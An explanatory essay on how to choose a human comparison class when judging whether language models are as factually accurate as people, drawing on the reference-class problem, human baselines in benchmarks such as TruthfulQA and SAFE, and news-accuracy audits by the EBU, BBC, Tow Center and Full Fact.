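# Choosing the comparison class when judging whether language models are as accurate as people

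## What it means to hold a language model to a human standard of accuracy

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often put factual questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on language models, and some of the answers are false. *Factuality* is the agreement of what a model writes with the world as reliable sources describe it. Researchers measure it by giving a model a set of questions, marking its answers and reporting what share is right or wrong.

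A model's hallucination rate means little by itself. Hallucination is the field's loose word for false or unsupported text that a model presents as fact. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that a later version of the announcement put the figure at 2%, and that OpenAI then went back to 4.2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that OpenAI's technical documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of items in it. A reader may conclude that Astra did better than Sol on whatever the test contained. But even a full description of the test would not show whether Astra is more accurate than a doctor, a newspaper or the reader's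 own memory, because there is no human figure to compare with the 4.2%.

Holding a language model to a human standard of accuracy means comparing its error rate with a human one. The *comparison class*, which philosophers and statisticians also call the reference class, is the group of people, texts or systems whose error rate is compared with the model's. The *comparator* is the member or members of that group that someone actually measures. For example, if the comparison class is doctors, the comparator might be forty doctors who sit a given test, and they may not be typical of doctors.

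### True to the world, or true to a document

A model can be wrong about the world or about a text the user gave it. Agreement with the supplied text is called *faithfulness*. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the FDA rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful.

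That summary is also false, but an answer can be unfaithful to its source without being false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken article is faithful to its source but repeats a false claim.

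Scores on the two properties can rank models in opposite orders. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, scores them separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro on keeping to a supplied document (74.2% against 69.0%), but lower on answering questions about the world from memory (63.2% against 76.4%).

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" covers. Bang and colleagues reserve the word for text that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 was not hallucinating if it named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics at the end of 2024, although its answer was false by then. They separate hallucination from factual error partly because judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and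 people may dispute who that should be. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts factual errors as hallucinations, along with statements that look factual but that nobody can verify. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things. People who compare a model with a colleague or a magazine usually want to know how often each gives false information, which is a question of factuality.

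### Terms for counting errors

The *per-claim error rate* is the share of claims that are false. The *per-response error rate* is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of four models answering real ChatGPT queries with web search on, shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The figures for GPT-4o were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did very slightly better per claim but slightly worse per response. The relationship between the two rates depends on how long the answers are and whether errors cluster.

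A *base rate* is how often errors occur in a defined body of text or set of questions. A reader can use it to estimate how likely a particular answer is to be wrong before looking into that answer.

Models can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that they do not know. Cheng and colleagues gave 2,104 short questions to o3 and GPT-5. o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5 55.7%, but GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions and o3 on only 1.9%. Of the questions that each attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. o3 therefore ranks higher if only correct answers count, but GPT-5 does if false answers are considered worse than missing ones. Comparing models with people involves the same choice when the people are willing to say that they don't know.

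Those questions were *closed-book*: the models had to answer from what they had absorbed in training. In an *open-book* test, the model or person can use search or documents. The questions were also *adversarially selected*, meaning they were chosen because models got them wrong. The researchers tried each candidate question on five models that anyone can download and run, and kept it only if all five failed. Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% is therefore a score on questions chosen because similar systems failed them, and does not show that it gets a quarter of everyday questions wrong. People may find different questions difficult.

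### The reference-class problem

Choosing a comparison class raises an old problem in the philosophy of probability. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated it by asking how likely a thirty-year-old man named John Smith is to live another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. All three frequencies can be correct, yet they suggest very different chances of survival for Smith. He belongs to all three classes, among many others, and nothing about him marks one as his true class.

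A natural reply is to follow Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who understood probability as long-run frequency, and use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. Venn had already seen the problems with this approach. As the class narrows, it has too few members to yield a stable frequency. Worse, classes may overlap without one containing the other. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from a stay in Madeira and that nine in ten consumptives benefit from one. A consumptive Englishman belongs to both classes, and the rule can't choose between them because neither is narrower in the relevant sense. One statistic suggests that the stay will harm him, and the other that it will help. Separate figures for consumptive Englishmen would be useful, but only if someone had collected them.

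Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem arise under rival accounts of probability as well as the one that equates probability with frequency. He proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, Smith has one chance of dying given that he is thirty and another given that he has cancer, and we need not look for a single unconditional chance behind them. A more recent paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argues that the problem is easier to manage when making many predictions at once, because statistical tools can then keep it small across the whole batch, though they cannot solve it for one individual.

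With language models the difficulty comes up in two places, and the first is in choosing a class for the model's claim. For example, the answer to one question in the Google suite is that triphosgene boils at 206 °C. When a model gives that answer, the claim belongs to several classes, including the model's claims in general, its claims about chemistry, its exact figures and its answers given without search. Each class has its own base rate, and here more data and better statistics do help.

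They help much less with the choice of a human comparison class. A chatbot resembles a colleague in that it replies at once, to one person, on whatever that person asks. It resembles a magazine in that it addresses a huge public in finished prose. These classes cross, much as in the Madeira case, and measuring their error rates more precisely would not tell anyone which to use. Venn wanted to predict what would happen to Smith, whereas people who compare a model with humans usually want to judge whether it is good enough, so their choice of class depends even more on what the comparison is for. Hájek's point still carries over quite directly, because "accurate by human standards" is incomplete until somebody specifies which humans, working under what conditions.

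### Deciding what is true and setting the bar

Fact-checkers appear in these arguments in two roles, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. A *checker* is whoever or whatever decides whether a claim is true, while a *comparator* is the standard the model has to meet. The same professional could serve in either role.

In the Google suite, three human annotators verified each closed-book question and its answer against the web, working from a proposed answer and a link. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then marked the tested models' responses against the verified answers. The annotators' verdicts determine what counts as correct, but they are not a human score, because they don't measure how many of the questions the annotators could have answered from memory.

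A subtler mistake is to compare a model with the people checking its claims without measuring their error rate too. Suppose a magazine's fact-checking desk finds that 3% of the claims in a model's answers are false. This doesn't show that the model is less accurate than the desk, because the desk may make errors too. An independent checker would have to measure the desk's error rate, since a desk that judged its own claims by its own verdicts would find no errors, however many it had made.

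How strictly an evaluator marks claims is a separate choice from how many false claims to tolerate. People sometimes confuse the two and object to a rigorous test because no human could meet its standard. An evaluator can check every claim to the last detail and still ask only that the model do as well as an ordinary colleague, provided that the colleague's answers are marked the same way.

Many of these discussions implicitly refer to an *idealised fact-checker*, who has all the time, sources and expertise needed and makes no mistakes. Imagining such a checker is useful for defining "false", because the definition then doesn't depend on the mistakes of real fact-checkers. But every model and every person fails when compared with this checker, who by definition has an error rate of zero.

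In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for truthfulness standards for AI, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) separate the role of checker, which humans may fill, from that of comparator, which other AI systems fill. They define a *negligent falsehood* as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A panel of experts, a dispersed crowd like the one that writes Wikipedia, or other AI systems might judge whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Whether the system was negligent is then judged by comparison with what other AI systems can do. Evans and colleagues define negligent falsehoods as likely to be false, rather than known to be false, because they accept that any real procedure for establishing the truth will make errors.

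### One model and four rates

Whether a language model counts as being as accurate as people depends on the human comparator, as an example with invented figures shows. In this example, one reliable checker marks all the claims in the same way. A model answers a large set of general questions, and 3% of its claims are false. An informed colleague gets 8% of claims wrong when answering from memory and 2% wrong with a search engine. In a fact-checked magazine covering the same topics, 0.3% of claims are false.

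| Comparator (all rates invented) | False claims per 1,000 | The model's 30 per 1,000, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, from memory | 80 | Fewer than half as many |
| Same colleague, with a search engine | 20 | Half as many again |
| Fact-checked magazine | 3 | Ten times as many |

The model is the same in every row, so someone could correctly report either that it is more accurate than a well-informed person or that it makes ten times as many errors as professional journalism.

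The two middle figures come from one colleague, whose error rate with a search engine is a quarter of the rate without one. Even "as accurate as this particular person" is therefore indefinite until we specify whether the person can search. The fair comparison seems to be one in which the colleague can search only if the model could. But a reader who would otherwise have asked the colleague to look the matter up has little reason to care about fairness to the model, which makes more mistakes than the colleague does with a search engine. The magazine's situation is different again, because it has days to check a page and can drop whatever it fails to confirm, a form of abstention that the 0.3% figure doesn't reflect.

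People hold four main views about which comparison class to use. The first compares the model with a similar person doing the same task, with the same time and access to sources. The second requires a model to be as accurate as a careful fact-checker, regardless of how accurate an ordinary person would be. The third, in *Truthful AI*, bases the standard on current technology, so a model falls short when it says something that current AI could have recognised as likely to be false. The fourth compares the model with the source that the reader would otherwise use.

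## Comparing the model with a similar person doing the same task

When someone complains that a chatbot makes things up, a common reply is that people do too. By a standard based on this reply, a model is accurate enough if it makes no more errors than a similar person would under the same conditions. That person might be a lawyer if the questions are legal, or a well-informed generalist if the chatbot takes questions about anything.

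### Why a human figure matters

People already act on what others tell them, and some of it is false. A manager who asks an analyst for the size of a market accepts some risk of a wrong answer, usually without knowing how large the risk is. Holders of this view treat that risk as the standard of trust people use in practice. If a model does the task with fewer errors, the manager is better off. It would be odd to call the model too unreliable to use while still relying on the analyst.

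An error rate also depends on how hard the questions are, and a human error rate on the same questions helps to separate their difficulty from the ability of whoever answers them. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a preliminary study of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. When users asked an early 2025 version to verify claims, it agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so much of the disagreement would have arisen even with a professional in Grok's place.

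A human control can also show that people do the same thing as a model in a supposed failure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, faulted GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for how it continued a story about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained but whose bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of language models, gave the same opening to 15 people in *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex*, and six of them also chose the bathing suit. Several were plainly joking, and finishing a story is not the same as answering a factual question, so the result is little evidence about accuracy. But it suggests that evaluators should tell people what they are being marked on before counting their errors.

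If a task has its own tolerance for error, an error rate can show that a model is unreliable without a human figure for comparison. A hospital that needs drug doses to be right 999 times in 1,000 can reject a model that is wrong one time in 50 without testing any pharmacists. If pharmacists were wrong just as often, they would also fall short of the standard, and the model would be no safer. A human figure is necessary if "unreliable" means less reliable than people. Some people hold that it is always necessary, and their argument is strongest for tasks that people already do and for which nobody has set a tolerance, which probably covers most of what people ask chatbots to do.

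### Amodei's remark and Sandberg's question

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the company's Code With Claude developer event in May 2025 that it depends on how one measures, but he suspected AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways. TechCrunch reported the remark, and Business Today relayed it in *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025).

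Amodei presented this as a suspicion, and little public evidence supports it. According to Business Today, he also spoke at VivaTech 2025, a technology fair in Paris, and recent internal tests had shown Claude 3.5 outperforming people on structured factual quizzes. The article doesn't identify the tests, the scores or the people. Business Today also published it on 26 May, even though VivaTech (2025) had announced that the fair would run from 11 to 14 June. Forrester's *What To Expect At Viva Technology 2025* (2025), a preview published the week before the fair, lists a different Anthropic executive, Mike Krieger, among the speakers. Anthropic may well have run such tests, but nobody can check the claim without knowing which questions it used and who answered them.

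In July 2026, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who studies the future of technology, asked the economist Robin Hanson about a Wired article that drew on audits of AI answers. Sandberg wanted to know whether the cited research had measured human error on the same task.

Any audit of a model can be compared with how a similar person would do on the same task, but the comparison may not favour the model. Fortune (2025) reported that eight AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly in a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked it to identify the source. They put all 1,600 queries to chatbots, so the study has no human error rate. However, they explained in the Columbia Journalism Review that they had deliberately chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original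 article among the first three results. A person with a search engine would probably have found most of the articles, so a human error rate would probably have made the tools look worse.

Evaluators often leave out human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks, or standard tests, most of which ask models questions about images. Only 49 had a *human baseline*, a score that people achieved on the same test.

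### The dispute over SAFE

Even when researchers measure people, they may not measure the people readers have in mind. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on SAFE, a system that uses a language model to check the output of other language models. SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one, and decides whether the results support it. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human raters on about 16,000 facts. The raters were the comparator because they, like the model, were checking facts.

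VentureBeat reported that SAFE and the raters agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found that SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the raters. The paper described this as "superhuman" performance at rating facts.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each side was wrong. SAFE and the raters disagreed on 28% of the facts. If the 100 sampled disagreements are representative, SAFE was right in 76% of such cases, and there the raters must have been wrong:

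- raters wrong: 0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 21% of all facts
- SAFE wrong: 0.28 × 0.24 ≈ 7% of all facts

Both figures are minimums, because the sample contained no facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed, and they may sometimes have made the same mistake. If both were wrong on one in ten of the facts they agreed on, each rate would rise by about seven percentage points, to roughly 28% for the raters and 14% for SAFE. The raters would then have made about twice as many errors as SAFE, rather than three times as many. The sample of only 100 facts also adds some uncertainty. With the usual allowance for this, the raters' minimum is between about 19% and 24%, and SAFE's is between about 4% and 9%. SAFE clearly did better than the raters on these figures.

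Marcus objected to the word "superhuman". The raters were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and he suggested that the word might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared this usage to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat largely agreed, and wrote that readers needed to know the raters' qualifications, their pay and how they checked.

We can't tell from the crowd workers' results how professional fact-checkers would have done on the same 16,000 facts. Professionals might not have done far better, even though the crowd workers' minimum error rate of 21% looks careless. The fact-checkers in the Grok study disagreed with one another on 36% of claims. If each claim has one correct verdict, at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong, so the fact-checkers were wrong at least 18% of the time on average. That 18% can't be compared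 with the crowd workers' 21%, because users of a social network had wanted those claims verified, and they may have been much harder than the facts SAFE checked. A professional's error rate on SAFE's facts could be above or below 7%.

Crowd workers may still have been a reasonable comparison for DeepMind's purpose. A laboratory that would otherwise pay crowd workers to rate thousands of model answers wants to know whether an automated system does that job better, and SAFE did. The problem was the claim that SAFE outperformed humans in general, when it had been compared with only one group of raters.

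Automated checking has improved a lot since then, but some of the strongest praise still isn't based on a measured comparison. Mike Caulfield, who has spent years building automated fact-checking tools, ran his own AI agent overnight on 82 photographs circulating on X. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". He had read all 82 checks and is well placed to say whether they were good. But "one person in a thousand" is a figure of speech, and measuring how the agent compares with people would require giving the same photographs to human fact-checkers.

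### Which person

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) shows how much the choice of people can change the result. Hartmann wanted to know whether language models could replace the student assistants who label data for linguists. The task was to read Reddit comments and decide whether the word "they" referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Each of the 73 human participants labelled 48 of the 174 comments. This task is different from recalling facts about the world, but its answers are right or wrong, and Hartmann recorded far more about the participants than most evaluators do.

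The participants came from three groups: seven local students in Zurich who had done well in linguistics classes, 41 crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific who had listed "English language" among their skills, and 25 other Prolific workers. Hartmann also calculated two composite scores, one from a majority vote and one from the better half of the participants after removing those who seemed inattentive.

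| Comparator in Hartmann's study | Accuracy | Errors per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 68.5% | 31.5 |
| Other crowd workers | 69.0% | 31.0 |
| Better half of screened participants | 78.5% | 21.5 |
| Local students | 80.8% | 19.2 |
| Majority vote of students and self-described experts | 86.2% | 13.8 |
| Best single student | 95.7% | 4.3 |
| *Best model (Kimi K3)* | *94.5%* | *5.5* |

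Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, made fewer than a fifth as many errors as the crowd workers and fewer than a third as many as the students, but one student still beat it. When Hartmann rescored the models on only the items that student had labelled, the best model scored 89.9%, so her lead was not due to easier items. She may not stay first, because newer models repeatedly displaced people from the top ten while Hartmann was preparing the article.

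The gap between students and crowd workers is less certain than it looks. With only seven students, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two of the seven had an advantage because they had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The result for the self-described experts is firmer, and it is a problem for anyone who recruits people online. They did no better than the other crowd workers, probably because many of them had not understood "English language" to mean linguistics. Reporting their score as that of "English-language experts" would have misled readers about their expertise.

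The right comparator depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Hartmann wanted people who would be good at the task, and so recruited only women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research had found that young women tend to lead changes in language. This suits a researcher deciding whether to hire a student or use a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people across the full range of mental abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Such a sample would do badly on many specialist questions, so a model could easily beat it and still be worse than anyone a user would think of consulting. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, asks evaluators to state whether their human score comes from average people or experts. The case of Hartmann's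 crowd workers suggests that evaluators should also say how they established the expertise.

### Under which conditions

The same person will make more or fewer errors depending on the circumstances. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known early comparison of people and models on factual questions, used 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of them truthfully, and the human score was 94%. GPT-3 is now several generations old, but the method used to obtain the human score is still instructive.

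The 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions, chosen at random. Lin and colleagues had recruited this participant partly to find out how often an outsider would disagree with their answers. They marked 6% of the participant's answers as false, and suspected that about a third of these were reasonable disagreements and the rest mistakes. A sample of 250 questions is enough to estimate one person's accuracy to within about three percentage points, but measuring how much accuracy varies between people would require more participants.

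The test also favoured the participant in two ways. The participant could use the internet, with a suggested limit of two minutes per question, whereas GPT-3 answered from memory. And while writing 437 of the questions, the researchers had discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. We don't know how much of the 36-point gap these advantages explain, because the participant didn't take a closed-book version of the test.

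Search access helps only if the person can tell good sources from bad ones. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on contradictory information, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. A professional researcher and a hurried volunteer with the same search engine may therefore reach different answers. An evaluator who reports only that people "had internet access" leaves out how well they could judge sources and how much time they had.

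Being allowed to say "I don't know" can also change the score. *TruthfulQA* counts "no comment" as truthful, so anyone who declined every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. On that measure the participant scored 87% and the best version of GPT-3 scored 21%, a gap of 66 points, compared with 36 for truthfulness alone. GPT-3 had been instructed to reply that it had no comment unless it was completely certain, and many of its truthful answers gave no information.

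Hartmann's study had the opposite rule. Participants could flag a choice as uncertain, but they still had to pick one of the three categories, and a wrong guess counted as an error. An unsure colleague would often say so instead of guessing. A test that forces people to guess therefore tends to overstate how often they mislead anyone in ordinary life, and may do the same for a model that would otherwise abstain.

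Pay and effort are harder to match, since a model needs no motivation to keep paying attention through a long test. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines behind claims that AI had overtaken people at understanding language. The best systems had outscored people on six of the ten language tests in SuperGLUE. On one of those six, a reading test, people had earned an average of $3.60 an hour. People earned $23.75 an hour on some of the other tests, and the pay for one was not disclosed. Tedeschi and colleagues suggested that low pay might explain part of the gap between people and systems, but they did not test the same people at different wages.

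They found other mismatches that had nothing to do with the participants' effort. People often answered only a small part of a test that the systems took in full. In one set of yes-or-no questions, people answered only 100, about 3% of the total. The answer keys also contained mistakes. For a question about what changes the motion of an object, one key marked "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. A system trained on similar examples might learn a key's quirks and score well, but a person who knows the right answer will lose the mark.

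Some of the choices favoured people. For most of the SuperGLUE tests, the human score was a majority vote among several workers, which cancels out individual slips. Hartmann's majority vote also scored higher than any group's average. A user who asks one colleague gets only that person's answer, so a pooled score is a higher standard than a comparison with a similar person requires. Because some errors favoured people and others favoured the systems, Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) considered human baselines vital for interpreting AI evaluations, but found existing ones neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

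Several groups have since drawn up rules for reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for evaluating chemical and biological risks from AI, asks for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks which humans took part, under which conditions, and how the evaluators made those conditions comparable to the model's. Reporting is still incomplete. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, only one stated a time limit for the people who took it.

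Better reporting would let readers see which conditions differed, but it would not settle what "the same conditions" are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. Those are fairly easy to match, but time is harder. A model may answer in ten seconds, which is barely enough for a person to read the question and type a search. An evaluator could give both sides the same budget. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the crowd workers, so the money for one crowd worker's verdict would have paid for about 20 from SAFE, or for a small part of one from a professional. Or the evaluator could let each side work as it normally would, with a few seconds for the model and an afternoon for the analyst. That is closest to the manager's actual choice, but the analyst's lower error rate might then be due only to the extra hours.

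## Comparing the model with a careful fact-checker

If a model only has to be as accurate as a similar person, it is allowed to be wrong as often as that person is. Some people consider this too lenient. Someone who asks a chatbot which benefits she can claim wants the right answer, and a wrong one harms her just as much even if most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake. A stricter standard is that a model should be as accurate as a careful fact-checker, who confirms each claim before approving it.

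### Why an ordinary person's mistakes may not excuse a model

Some factual questions leave little tolerance for error. For example, a taxpayer who relies on a false answer about capital gains tax still owes the tax. After testing how well models answer questions about UK public services, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, wrote that "there is no room for inaccuracies" when users ask what capital gains tax is.

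Publishers already promise readers that they check what they publish, and a chatbot that answers news questions does part of a publisher's job. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, describe a good answer in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Their accuracy checklist begins with "All facts presented by the assistant are accurate", a standard they take from the values of public service journalism.

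The broadcasters also have their own reputations to protect, because chatbots cite them by name. The accompanying study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search tool, which stated that according to Czech Radio the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia. Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors. In the press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU warned that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing. He said this can put them off taking part in democracy, though the study didn't test either claim.

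Audience size may matter too. Google says that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, have 2.5 billion users a month. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites this figure in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* and argues that the accuracy of such tools is now as much a public concern as that of broadcast media or government statistics.

A company whose model answers billions of questions has less of an excuse for a common error than a colleague does, because it can reasonably put far more effort into preventing one. People forgive a colleague's slip partly because it would make no sense for her to spend an afternoon confirming a remark that one person will hear. A magazine employs fact-checkers because thousands of people will read each page. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and nobody can check it before it appears, so the company has to put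 the effort into the model, its search tools and its automatic checks. This is a better argument for a stricter standard than the size of the audience, which is not enough by itself. A model that gets 3% of a billion questions wrong gives 30 million false answers, but colleagues who get 8% wrong would have given 80 million.

Readers cannot easily check answers themselves, either. Journalists who marked answers for the EBU and the BBC reported that marking a single answer could take several hours. Many readers also see no need to check. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries.

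### How audits build the standard in

Most public audits of chatbots hold them to the standard of a careful fact-checker. Experts read each answer, record what is wrong with it and report the share of answers that fail. Because people don't take the same test, the audits can only compare the chatbots with an idealised fact-checker.

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The assistants were ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o), Google's Gemini (on 2.5 Flash), Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The organisers took the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to trick the assistants, though they asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

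Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that weren't in its reporting. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which guards against false alarms but not against errors the journalists missed. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that human evaluators do let fluent wrong answers pass.

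The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. For example, an assistant might give no source, or link to a page that didn't support its claim. The assistants' ranking also depends on which of these figures one uses. The last column below comes from the study's published counts and leaves out misquotation, which the journalists marked separately.

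| Assistant (free version, mid-2025) | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score, 76%, but the fewest answers with seriously wrong facts. When misquotations are included, the rate for all four assistants is between 18% and 22%. The 76% is therefore several times higher than Gemini's rate of false answers.

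Marking on several criteria also raises the share of answers that fail at least one, whoever wrote them. Someone who failed each of five independent criteria one time in ten would fail at least one in 41% of answers (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A journalist would fail some criteria too, so it is hard to know how bad 45% is without a human figure.

The study did not measure human error on the same task, which is what Sandberg had asked about. The organisers' stated aim was to find out how common the problems were across countries, which doesn't require a human score. In their conclusion, however, they write that if assistants keep improving, it will become more pressing to decide what level of performance is "good enough". They concede that all media organisations occasionally make errors of the same type, but argue that newsrooms, unlike assistants, have ways to find, admit and correct them.

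These results describe free products that are now several generations old and were already improving. BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers from December 2024 and in 37% in 2025, although the samples were small and the methods differed slightly.

Full Fact published the first report from a more recent audit, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, in October 2026 under the title *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They tested five models, according to *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade news item from Disrupts. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's team compared the responses with its own benchmark answers and marked them by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness,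 consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving a balanced account and not amplifying misinformation. Asking daily also reveals when a chatbot is right one day and wrong the next, which a single test would miss.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

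A well-informed person in London might easily make the mistake about the four nations. A model that made it could pass a comparison with her, but its answer would still be wrong for a reader in Scotland. Full Fact wants to hold chatbots to "the same high standards we expect from people in public life". This describes how strictly it marks chatbots, not how accurate people in public life are. In the design Full Fact describes, no people answer the 22 questions. Putting the questions to a few dozen members of parliament would provide an interesting human baseline.

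In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a still larger audit, experts judged 12,542 answers from four of the chatbots Americans use most. They found a material flaw in 90% of answers about the 2026 midterm elections. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. The EBU and BBC's 45% measures something different, so the two figures don't show that chatbots got worse between the audits.

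### A standard that nobody meets

People also fail the idealised fact-checker's standard, so a model that fails it may still be more accurate than a real fact-checker. None of these audits could detect this, because the auditors didn't mark any professional's work by the same rules. The EBU and the BBC could have done so fairly easily. Their journalists already didn't know which assistant had written each answer, so the organisers could have mixed in answers by reporters from other newsrooms, written in the same format.

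Defenders of the standard reply that it is a target. A hospital that aims never to operate on the wrong patient will probably fail eventually, but aiming for the national average error rate instead would be strange. A target of zero errors is also useful without a figure for human accuracy, because auditors can rank models by how far they fall short of it and can follow one product over time, as the BBC did. But before readers can use the target to decide whether to use a model today, someone has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. The EBU and the BBC left this open when they asked what would be "good enough".

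The standard is also less demanding than it sounds if a model can decline to answer, much as a magazine drops whatever it can't confirm. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center study published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), tested eight AI search tools in February 2025: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They marked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and address. Some publishers block these tools, so the researchers didn't expect every answer to be right, but they did expect a tool to decline or express doubt when it couldn't identify an article.

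Most of the tools rarely declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, and declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT never declined, and it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers although it misidentified 134 articles. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more queries right than the free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they were less likely to decline. An answer with the right article and publisher but a dead link counted as partially incorrect, which will have lowered Grok 3's score, because 154 of its citations led to error pages.

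The assistants in the EBU and BBC study also rarely declined to answer, refusing 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have stated the limits of what anyone knew.

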